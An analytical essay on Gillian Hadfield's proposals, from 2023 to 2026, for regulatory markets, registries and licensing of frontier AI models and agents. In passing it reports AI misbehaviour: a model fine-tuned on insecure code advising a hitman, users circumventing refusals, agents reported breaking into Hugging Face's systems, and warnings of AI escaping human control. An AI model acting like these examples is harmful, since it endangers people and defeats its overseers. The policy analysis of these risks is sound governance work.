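# Gillian Hadfield's proposals for registering, licensing and regulating frontier AI, 2023–2026

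## Hadfield's view of AI regulation before the 2023 proposals

Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who studies how societies make and apply rules. Since July 2023 she has argued that governments should require developers to register their frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are at least as capable as any now in use and whose abilities and risks nobody yet knows well. She has co-written two papers on licensing such models, and since 2024 she has extended the registration idea to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. These proposals draw on earlier work about law and markets, most of which was not about AI.

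Hadfield earned a doctorate in economics jointly with a law degree and worked for years on access to justice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast interview, she says she became interested in technology and regulation in the mid-2000s, when she came to think that nineteenth-century lawmaking methods no longer suited a fast, global economy. Her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) made that case at length. She became an independent policy adviser to OpenAI in 2018 and still held the role in July 2023 according to her biography in Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). The role had probably ended by August 2026, since her biography in an article on AI agents by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) doesn't mention OpenAI. That biography lists her as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance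 at Johns Hopkins University, with a visiting research position at Google.

### Legal infrastructure and the instruments of regulation

Hadfield's central term is legal infrastructure, by which she means the institutions and procedures that produce and apply legal rules, rather than the rules themselves. For a ban on discrimination in lending, the infrastructure includes the court that hears the complaint, the agency that investigates it, and the public record where a claimant can find out whom to sue. In the podcast she gives the fall of the Soviet Union as an example of why this infrastructure matters. Economists expected markets to flourish once the state gave up control of industry, but they did not flourish where nobody could enforce a contract or a property right. She concludes that markets depend on regulation. For AI, she is therefore more concerned with who could write good rules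 and keep them current than with which rules to pass.

Four instruments recur in this debate, and people often confuse them.

- Disclosure obliges someone to hand over information. An inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works.
- Registration obliges a person, company or product to be known to an official registry before it may operate, as a car must be before it goes on the road.
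- A licence is official permission, which the authority gives only to applicants who meet set standards. Lawyers need one to give legal advice.
- An audit is a check by someone else on whether an organisation did what it claims or what the law demands. Accountants audit a company's books.

The instruments are easy to combine (a registry usually requires some disclosure), and their legal names can mislead. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after deciding that it is safe enough, so the registration is in effect a licence. A scheme is licensing if an official may reject an applicant who has filled in the form completely and honestly.

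A government can regulate uses of AI, with rules for employers that screen job applicants, banks that score borrowers or companies that sell devices for reading medical scans. Or it can regulate the models themselves, with duties on the developer of a general-purpose system whatever its customers do with it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, allows that the first approach may have been enough until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most earlier systems did one narrow job, and an identifiable business was responsible for each, so the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, borrowed from product safety law. A large language model fits that scheme badly, because its possible uses have no obvious limit and the businesses that build on it cannot see how its developer made it. Hadfield compares AI to electricity, which governments regulate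 at the source as well as in the appliances that run on it.

### The regulatory market

Hadfield developed her main pre-2023 proposal for AI with Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020, first released in December 2019) starts from two kinds of danger: people misusing powerful technology, and AI systems pursuing goals that diverge from those of the people they affect. Clark and Hadfield's examples of harm are racially biased software in bail hearings, fake accounts in elections and a self-driving car crash, and the case they work through in detail concerns doctored images that fool the software in commercial drones. They do not discuss human extinction. Hadfield's 2026 article lists existential risk among the open questions. She notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments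 to act on it at once, while Yann LeCun finds the idea ridiculous, and she sides with neither.

In 2019, Clark and Hadfield worried that governments lacked the resources to invent methods of control as fast as companies invented things to control. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Leaving the work to industry had a different drawback. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the argument that was published in the journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026, Hadfield and Clark call it a democratic deficit, because private engineers end up deciding how much risk or unfairness the public must accept. They give an example from their own research. To read the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by summer 2022, they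 had to pay about $2,500 and promise not to share them.

A regulatory market splits the job between the state and private firms. It works as follows.

1. The government sets an outcome. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, each of which must first show that its methods achieve the outcome.
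3. It requires every company in the field to hire one of them. The company may choose its regulator and may switch.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, tests its clients against them and penalises those that fall short.
5. The government audits the regulators. One that misses the outcome can have its licence suspended or revoked.

Under Clark and Hadfield's scheme, the government licenses private regulators, and an AI developer needs a contract with one of them but no licence of its own. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but the government requires the same outcome from all of them. Clark and Hadfield hoped that the prospect of profit would draw engineers away from AI companies to work on checking them, and they suggested that OpenAI's own safety team might one day become a regulatory start-up. Both worked for OpenAI at the time, Hadfield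 on contract.

The examples in the 2019 paper are mostly uses of AI, such as in cars, banks and drones. The *Jurimetrics* version adds the example of a frontier model subject to a limit on bioweapon risk. Under the limit in Hadfield's 2026 article, the model must not make it more likely that a non-state actor can develop a bioweapon than existing tools without AI already do. The government would announce when it expected to license testing companies and set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. This duty would cover both closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because there is no agreed measure of the risk, the government would appoint a group of experts to assess the testing companies. Each company would show the group how it red-teams a model, or attacks it to find weaknesses. The group would then judge whether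 a pass from that company "warrants high confidence" that the model resists the best known attempts to extract help with dangerous toxins. A developer would choose a licensed company, pay it and meet its requirements, and would be in good standing with the state as long as it remained so with the company. The experts would continue to examine the testing companies, often at first, and over time would replace the general principle with more exact criteria.

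Parts of Hadfield's model already exist in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve those rules. FINRA acts against brokers that fail to set up the internal supervision it demands, while the Commission acts against those that break securities law. Hadfield points out that, unlike the private regulators in her model, FINRA has no competitor and the Commission does not judge it by outcomes. According to Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA had exceeded its authority by expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. An American regulatory market for AI would probably face the same challenge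 the first time a private regulator tried to shut a developer out.

Legal services in England and Wales have come closer to the full design. Under a 2007 Act, a government-appointed board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and by 2019 there were nine. Clark and Hadfield report that the regulators barely competed. Each governed its own professional title, which required its own long training, so a solicitor could not easily switch to a cheaper or better regulator, and the regulators carried on much as before. A scheme for medical devices had a more promising start. Five countries agreed to accept a single audit by an approved private auditor, and the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. The scheme tested a market for auditors, but because governments still wrote the standards, it did not test whether private firms could write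 them.

### Whether developers would shop for a lenient regulator

Companies that choose and pay their own regulators have an incentive to choose lenient ones. Clark and Hadfield themselves provide the best evidence for this concern. Credit rating agencies took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated, while American regulators relied on the ratings and hardly supervised the agencies. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Boeing's case was worse in one respect, because the Federal Aviation Administration let the company's own staff do much of the safety certification. In 2015, government investigators found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for manufacturers and had reviewed the work of nine in a year.

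In her 2026 reply, Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, and sees this as partly a benefit because it pushes them to make compliance cheaper. She argues that this desire to please is limited because their "market share drops to zero if government determines that they have failed", so an overly lenient regulator would risk its whole business to win a few more clients. Its competitors would have reason to report it, and the government would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies. She thinks industry capture is probably no more likely than with public agencies, whose political leaders need campaign money and whose staff may hope for jobs in the industry.

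Judging private regulators by their results works well where failures show up in the statistics. If one regulator's self-driving cars crash more often than another's, the government can see it within months and act. The approach is much weaker for bioweapons, because the harm is rare and may never happen. A careless testing company and a careful one could have identical records until a disaster occurred. The government would have to judge the companies by their methods, which takes much of the expertise it hired them to provide. Hadfield concedes a good deal of this. She writes that the science of evaluating AI still has to be built, and that the integrity of the model depends on the government's capacity to regulate the regulators.

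As a partial remedy, the 2019 paper proposes that governments themselves attack systems to test a regulator's procedures. An agency could similarly give every licensed company a model with a hidden flaw and see which ones miss it. This would expose lazy checking, but only for the kinds of flaw the agency already knows how to plant.

The threat to revoke a licence must also be believable. Financial rules had come to depend so heavily on the big rating agencies that nobody could credibly threaten to remove one. Clark and Hadfield warn that a field with only two or three developers could not support competing regulators, and frontier AI may have nearly as few. Closing one of two testing companies could leave its clients without an alternative, and a government anxious about foreign competition would hesitate to do it. Her reply therefore looks sound for cars or hiring software but doubtful for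 frontier models.

### The idea in 2026

Hadfield still supports regulatory markets, which her 2026 article presents as one of three pieces of legal infrastructure that AI needs, alongside a registry for frontier models and another for agents. She now calls the private regulators "regulatory service providers", but hiring one remains compulsory and the government still sets the outcomes. She and Clark do not propose the model for every problem, and they admit that it cannot create the political will to regulate.

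State legislatures have taken up parts of it. California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put the idea into law, backed by Fathom, an organisation whose co-founder, Andrew Freedman, credits Hadfield with much of the thinking. The 2025 version imposed no duty on developers and instead offered them a reward, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes as civil immunity for AI that a private body had certified. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe a milder protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut in court. The digest of the law that California enacted on 9 September 2026 does not include that protection. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The office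 of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. Developers in California can therefore avoid strict verifiers by hiring none, which Hadfield's model was meant to prevent.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to retain an independent third-party auditor every year from 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These auditors check compliance with the Act, whereas Hadfield's regulators would devise the technical requirements and compete over them. Two other states have gone less far: according to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. None of these states has enacted Hadfield's whole model. The closest proposal is a federal discussion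 draft, the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, according to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee the verifiers, and large frontier developers would retain them to perform audits.

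## Registering frontier models with government

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed that governments keep a register of the most advanced AI models and forbid anyone to deploy or use such a model until its developer had registered it. This proposal was much simpler than a regulatory market. Her co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly.

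### Three versions of the registry

Hadfield and two colleagues defined the threshold by size and capability, and set it slightly above GPT-4. The developer of a model above the threshold would tell a secure government office the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office would keep this information confidential, and the company would keep the model itself. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, as would deploying one, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that deceived the office would, at a minimum, lose its registration. Hadfield and her colleagues thought existing American laws, such as those on export control, might allow the government to start without new legislation. They contrasted their plan with the EU AI Act, then in draft, which would have put details of such models in a public database and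 imposed further duties.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a report that Hadfield co-wrote, turned the idea into a detailed design. A developer would have to report:

- its legal name and contact details
- the model's size, training compute and general architecture, and whether outsiders can download it
- the amount and types of training data
- the hardware and security measures
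- the model's intended uses, the tests the developer ran and their results
- how the developer monitors the model after release

Developers would need to report a model's size and compute only to within 10%. They would check their entries twice a year, and could file similar versions of a model as one family. A new version would need a full entry if, for example, it exceeded the largest model in the family by 20% in size, compute or data. A developer that failed to comply would be fined a share of its annual turnover. The public could search the registry only to see whether a model was on it.

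McKernon and colleagues left licensing and mandatory standards out of the registry because they judged safety tests too immature to support either. They also wanted government to run the registry with minimal outsourcing, and cited the credit rating agencies and Boeing as warnings. Clark and Hadfield had described the same failures when arguing for private regulators, so Hadfield has co-written two proposals that draw different lessons from them. The two positions are compatible if government must build its own expertise before it can supervise private regulators.

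In her 2026 article, Hadfield compares a business that buys AI services to an employer, who must check that a recruit has the right to work. The business would verify a model's registration continually, perhaps every time its software called the model. If officials found a serious enough danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would be legally required to stop using the model.

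### The case for seeing first

Hadfield argues that governments should require registration of frontier models now, before anyone settles how large the risks are. In her view, the models are general-purpose, so rules for particular uses will not cover everything they can do, and nobody understands them well enough to predict their behaviour. She adds that companies build the models in secret, that governments cannot regulate them without information about them, and that disclosure would burden developers little.

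Few people dispute that the models are general-purpose, but that does not prove the model is the best place to intervene. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined a widely reported study in which students used chatbots to learn how someone might start a pandemic, and found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Controls on laboratories and raw materials might reduce that danger more than a register of language models would. Cuéllar, who helped propose registration, is one of this critique's eleven authors.

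The second premise is sound. In one experiment that Hadfield cites, extra training on insecure code led a model to advise people unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. But ignorance also limits what a registry can collect. Developers would report the tests they had run and the dangers they knew of, so the registry would miss the dangers they had not discovered, including the worst ones.

A December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic is good evidence of secrecy among developers. The company said it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). American policymakers had been using 10²⁶ as a threshold since 2023, but the public learned that most of these models fell below it only because Anthropic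 chose to say so. Open-weight developers are secretive too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

A government can make a company liable for harm without knowing how its product works, so "you can't regulate what you can't see" is too strong as a general rule. Guha and colleagues argue more narrowly that registration helps most when officials can name a decision they would make with the information. They also doubt that officials would enforce a duty to register. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to register their results, but in one sample almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules. The agencies could have imposed penalties of thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so. In favor of registration, Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds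 misreported less once they had to register. They add that a registry gives each model a fixed identity, so officials can tell whether two accident reports concern the same system.

Registration would be a small expense for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model, since it already knows most of what it would have to disclose. The government would spend more, because it would need staff who can understand the entries and protect them from spies. Hadfield sees hiring these experts as a benefit, since any later regulator could be built around them. A low registration threshold would raise these costs. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and warn that even a small fraction could overwhelm a registry. They also fear that paperwork would deter independent researchers, who have produced much of what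 the public knows about these systems.

The argument holds for confidential disclosure by a handful of large companies, which is worth having whether Bengio or LeCun is right about the risks. It is weaker for the off-switch, because stopping a service that thousands of businesses rely on is expensive, and a government would need some view of the danger first.

### One model from filing to suspension

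Suppose that a company wants to sell access to a language model it trained with 8×10²⁵ operations, and that the threshold is low enough to cover the model. Under the 2024 design, the company registers the model before release and receives an identifier and a digital certificate, without the registry deciding whether the model is safe.

If a bank wanted to use the model to answer customers' questions, its lawyers would look up the model's identifier and have the developer guarantee in the contract that the model is registered. Under the 2026 version of the proposal, the bank's software would also check the model's status each time it sent a question.

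Some months later another developer tells the registry that its own, similar model has a dangerous ability that nobody else has tested for. Hadfield herself gives this as an example of a reason to suspend an entry. Officials question the first company, find its answers inadequate and suspend its entry. The bank's next check fails, and it must stop using the model or risk a fine. The same happens to every other business customer in the country. The method's main attraction is that it works without officials having to track those customers down, even if the developer is abroad.

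Enforcing registration through the businesses that use a model leaves gaps. McKernon and colleagues doubt that prosecuting individual members of the public would be worthwhile, so private users of a foreign service could probably keep using it. Suspending a model's registration would not stop its developer from running it internally, which the licensing proposals address with duties that begin before deployment. Someone must also decide what a bank's software does when it cannot get a response from the registry. Letting it continue would allow anyone who can block the check to defeat a suspension, but making it stop would mean that a fault at the registry could interrupt every business that uses a registered model.

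Hadfield's article would let the registry suspend a product if its risks are "significant enough", but gives no further test. That power makes the registry look much like a licensing authority.

### Which thresholds would catch it

The 2023 threshold would almost certainly cover this hypothetical model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but McKernon and colleagues, using Epoch AI's database, put the largest training run known in 2024, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 10²⁵ operations. That figure is only a rough ceiling for GPT-4, but the hypothetical model used about eight times as many operations. If its developer was competent, it would also be far more capable than GPT-4, because methods have improved since 2023.

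A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss it by a fifth, and would also miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

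McKernon and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by proposing several example thresholds. A model would have to be registered if its training used 10²⁶ operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of text), or if it runs with 10¹² active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses at any one time. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the active parameters times the tokens. By that estimate, a model with 300 billion active parameters trained on 44 trillion tokens would use about 8×10²⁵ operations and fall below all three thresholds.

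Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a model trained with only 10²³ operations would still have to register if someone had shown that it makes it easier to, for example, develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But the proposal does not require developers to run any particular test. A company that never looked for such an ability could stay off the register, and the government would lack the information that registration was meant to provide.

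Guha and colleagues had warned that regulators who set a threshold by model size might soon have to lower it as small models improved. Thresholds based on training compute now have the same problem. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish said regulation had not covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it used the higher threshold alone.

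A fixed capability threshold has the opposite fault, because it covers more models every year. McKernon and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If that rate has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with roughly a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the compute. A register of every model above GPT-4's level would by now include many that no one considers advanced. Hadfield expected the threshold to move, and says she based it on the limit of the government's knowledge, not on the level at which models become dangerous. That answers the objection by Guha and colleagues that registration criteria may not correspond to risk, but it fits less well with the 2024 report, whose stated goal was to register all models that might do significant harm.

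Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures after OpenAI had released its own. Loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations ignores. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A registry could reasonably ask for loss, compute and test results, and let any one of them trigger the duty to register.

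### Open-weight models

If the company in the example published its model's weights, the off-switch would largely fail. The bank could run its own copy without calling an outside service, so nothing would prompt a check. Officials could still fine the bank for using a suspended model and order hosting companies to remove it. But they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and someone planning an attack would keep theirs. McKernon and colleagues recognise this and expect that open models may have to meet stricter safety requirements before release. Their own registry includes no such requirements. Developers would only have to file before release, so officials might learn of a dangerous open model too late to act.

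In her article, Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads for internal use, and says open-weight models fall outside the frontier because they are "considerably smaller than GPT4". That claim was doubtful even when she wrote it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues put its training data at 16 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 4×10²⁵ operations, which is at least comparable with the largest run they knew of. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the model only 71 days behind the best public closed model at its release, so it matched a score first reached more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

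By December 2026 the claim was clearly out of date as a statement about capability. Raschka found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates the average gap at about four months. These comparisons measure performance, not size, but the 2023 threshold was partly about capability, and both models are far more capable than GPT-4.

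Whether a registry would cover open-weight models depends on how its threshold moves. If the threshold stays near GPT-4, they must register, along with many others. If it always sits just above the best model in use, an open-weight model that trails by three months may never have to. That would exempt the models a government is least able to withdraw. A registry could avoid this by setting a lower threshold for open-weight models, but the burden would then fall on the open developers and researchers whom Guha and colleagues want to protect.

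### Registering companies instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the company rather than the model. A developer's duties would depend on something like its annual spending on AI research, whatever the size of any one training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it guards its secrets and uses its unreleased systems. Basing duties on the company would also spare start-ups and universities.

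Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for a rule that applies to the largest developers. Such a rule would have covered the company throughout 2026, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute did not cover most of its models. McCandlish likewise wants regulation to consider the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the scale of single training runs.

However, a list of companies would not be enough for Hadfield's purposes. A buyer needs to know whether a particular model is in good standing, and officials who find a fault in one model should be able to suspend it without shutting down the whole company. A spending test could also miss a small developer that found a much cheaper method. A registry could combine the two approaches fairly easily by requiring companies above a certain size to register each of their important models. Anthropic's proposal already mixes the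 two, with a lower compute threshold for large developers.

### Registration and reporting laws

China has the most extensive registration system. McKernon and colleagues describe a national registry for algorithms that generate content or could sway public opinion. Providers must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. Its main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion, and the filings reveal little about how a model works. Hadfield notes that a 2024 draft standard would also have required models to answer a set share of test questions "correctly" as a condition for a licence.

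The EU AI Act sets up a database of AI systems for high-risk uses such as law enforcement, which McKernon and colleagues describe as primarily a contact directory. A separate scheme in the Act is closer to Hadfield's idea. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not require customers to check the list before they buy.

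President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report on training plans, security and the results of certain safety tests. It went further than Hadfield's proposed registry by covering training that was planned or under way. It did not ban the use of unreported models. No known model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

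California's SB 53 (2025) also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some of the visibility that Hadfield wants, mostly through public documents, but the law creates no register of models and gives buyers nothing to verify. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, appears to come closer to her proposal because it requires large developers to file a statement about themselves and their owners with a new state office, though this would register companies rather than models. Illinois requires yearly outside audits, which do not register models either.

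A company that used 8×10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model would have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in Europe. The same model would fall below California's threshold.

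## Licensing and mandatory safety duties for frontier models

A registry records who is deploying a frontier model but does not let governments decide who may. Hadfield has co-authored two papers that consider giving governments that power. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed licences as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as the registry proposal. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt work on them.

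### The 2023 paper

Anderljung and colleagues worry about general-purpose models that might help someone design a biological weapon, carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or escape human control. They give three reasons why rules for risky uses alone would not prevent such harm. First, a model's abilities are hard to foresee, because particular skills can appear suddenly even though overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Second, deployment is hard to make safe, because users keep finding ways around a model's refusals and the same skill can be used for advertising or propaganda. Third, models can spread quickly. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars but running it cost very little, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers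 in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

The paper proposes three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for government to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Hadfield's registry would provide only the second. The options for compliance range from voluntary certification, which the paper calls insufficient by itself, through an authority that can fine developers or bar them from the market, to licences.

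As initial standards, the paper proposes that developers test for dangerous abilities and for how reliably they can control the model, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide how to release it. Developers would repeat the assessment after release, perhaps every three months. The paper sketches four levels of risk. A chatbot that answers school biology questions needs no special restrictions. An assistant that can digest the scientific literature might need close monitoring for a year, because nobody can be sure what later improvements will let it do. One that helps create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

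A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely, and the developer would keep the licence only while meeting the safety standards. Drug companies need similar approval before they can sell a medicine. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require a company to protect its models against theft and to assess the risks before it begins a training run. The paper cites the precedent of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them. Its two main reasons for licensing development are that thieves can take a model before its release and that companies already use unreleased models internally. Either licence could apply to the company or to the activity.

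The paper says licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. It says that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 might have been too burdensome. It also warns that premature rules could lock in poor requirements and hold back safety research. Regulators without expertise could fall under the industry's influence, it adds, and licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

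### Capability triggers and safety cases

Bengio and colleagues were more alarmed, warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems and that this could lead to human extinction. They proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, because experts disagreed about how soon such systems might arrive. A legislator who thinks AI is overhyped could vote for such rules and expect them never to apply.

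They also wanted more visibility than Hadfield's registry would give. Developers would register key information about frontier systems and their data throughout the systems' lives. Outside auditors would have on-site access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, and could train it further to test what it might be made to do.

A capability trigger relies on tests, which the *Science* paper acknowledges can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The paper therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system's risks are acceptable. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this.

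Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its safety case might claim that the released version will not enable an unskilled attacker to break into a hospital's network. The developer would list the ways this claim could fail (a user might trick the model into helping, or a thief might copy the weights), describe a safeguard against each, and show how well the safeguards held up in testing. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, have its own experts and outside auditors check the argument for weaknesses, and hold the developer liable if the claim proved false.

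Requiring developers to show that their systems are safe gives most of the work to the people who know the systems best, but it also lets them choose the evidence. Officials would need a lot of expertise to notice what was missing, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can acquire it quickly. For the most capable systems, the requirement may be impossible to meet, because neither developers nor regulators can prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. It would then work as a ban. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept this in their *Science* paper, since they want governments to be able to halt development "until adequate protections are ready".

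The paper argues that governments "must be prepared" to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit their autonomy in important social roles, and require security that could keep out state-backed hackers. It calls for governments to build the capacity for these measures immediately, but not to require licences yet.

### How much of this is Hadfield's view

Hadfield's name on the 2023 paper is weak evidence of what she thinks. She is one of 18 authors listed alphabetically after the first six, without the mark that identifies significant contributors. The paper counts feedback or attendance at a workshop as a contribution, and it states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. It lists OpenAI among the affiliations of Hadfield and three other authors, and some authors worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so people affiliated with companies that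 would need licences contributed to the proposal. The *Science* paper calls itself a consensus paper, so it is fair to attribute its main recommendations to all 25 authors, including her.

Hadfield's other work is more cautious about licensing. In their July 2023 proposal, she and her colleagues described registration as a foundation for licensing where policymakers later saw a need, such as for models that manage the power grid. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues kept licensing out of the registry but allowed that a separate licensing scheme might later be built on it. Hadfield does not call for model licences in her 2026 article. These positions are reasonably consistent as a sequence in which governments register models now and license the most dangerous ones later if the evidence supports it.

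Two differences are harder to explain. The *Science* paper says governments should do more than make companies report the results of "voluntary or underspecified" tests shortly before deployment. Four months later, the registry report that Hadfield co-wrote proposed something close to that kind of reporting, in which developers would file, before release, the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run. And in 2026 she treated the existence of extreme risk as an open dispute between scientists, though she had signed a warning about extinction two years before. She may have thought that a modest registry proposed without taking sides in that dispute had a better chance of becoming law. If so, the registry is only the first part of what she wants.

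### Whether a registry that can suspend a model is a licence

McKernon and colleagues note that a government may enforce mandatory standards without ever removing a product from sale, whereas a licensing scheme controls both a product's entry to the market and its removal. Hadfield's registry lacks that control over entry because it could not turn away a developer that files honestly. Under her 2026 version, however, it could later suspend that developer's model, as a licensing scheme could.

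The nearest comparison is probably a product recall. Under a licence, the developer cannot sell a model until it shows that the model is safe, whereas a recall power lets sales continue until officials find a danger. This difference holds as long as officials rarely use the power. If they could suspend a model the day after its developer filed, every cautious company would ask for informal clearance first, and the registry would in practice become a licensing office.

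The distinction between registration and licensing is also unclear in existing schemes. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to register, undergo security checks and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as a precedent for requiring approval during development, while McKernon and colleagues cite it as an example of a registry.

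A registry that sets no safety standards can still suspend a model for a faulty filing or a breach of another law, such as export controls or the ban on biological weapons. In the 2023 version of the proposal, the ground was a faulty filing, so a developer that filed honestly did not risk suspension. Hadfield expects other agencies and departments to write many of the rules for AI, which the registry could then enforce.

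The undefined risk test in her 2026 article goes beyond both. Officials could stop a model whose developer had broken no rule, and the developer would not know what to change to have the suspension lifted. Under a safer version, the law would name the dangers that justify an emergency suspension, require written reasons, and end the suspension after a few weeks unless a court or another agency extended it. The registry would then need a safety standard after all, but only for emergencies.

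### Objections to licensing

Before Anderljung and colleagues published their 2023 paper, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that falling costs would put capable models within reach of too many developers to police. Anderljung and colleagues accept that their plan depends on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, they write, governments should focus on how people use the models and on defending against attacks.

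Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but the best Chinese open-weight model trails theirs by about three months. A licence that restrained only American companies would therefore provide a delay of a few months, which can still be valuable. The 2023 paper suggests treating the open release of dangerous models the way security researchers treat a newly discovered software flaw, which they keep quiet about until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

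The paper is less convincing on definitions. It says its own definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law, and that none of the alternatives it considers is fully satisfactory. If a law covered models with dangerous abilities, for example, someone would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the law applied to it. Some of its authors would prefer to cover any model that goes beyond existing capabilities, which is closer to the threshold in Hadfield's registry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would avoid the problem, and licensing could also apply to companies.

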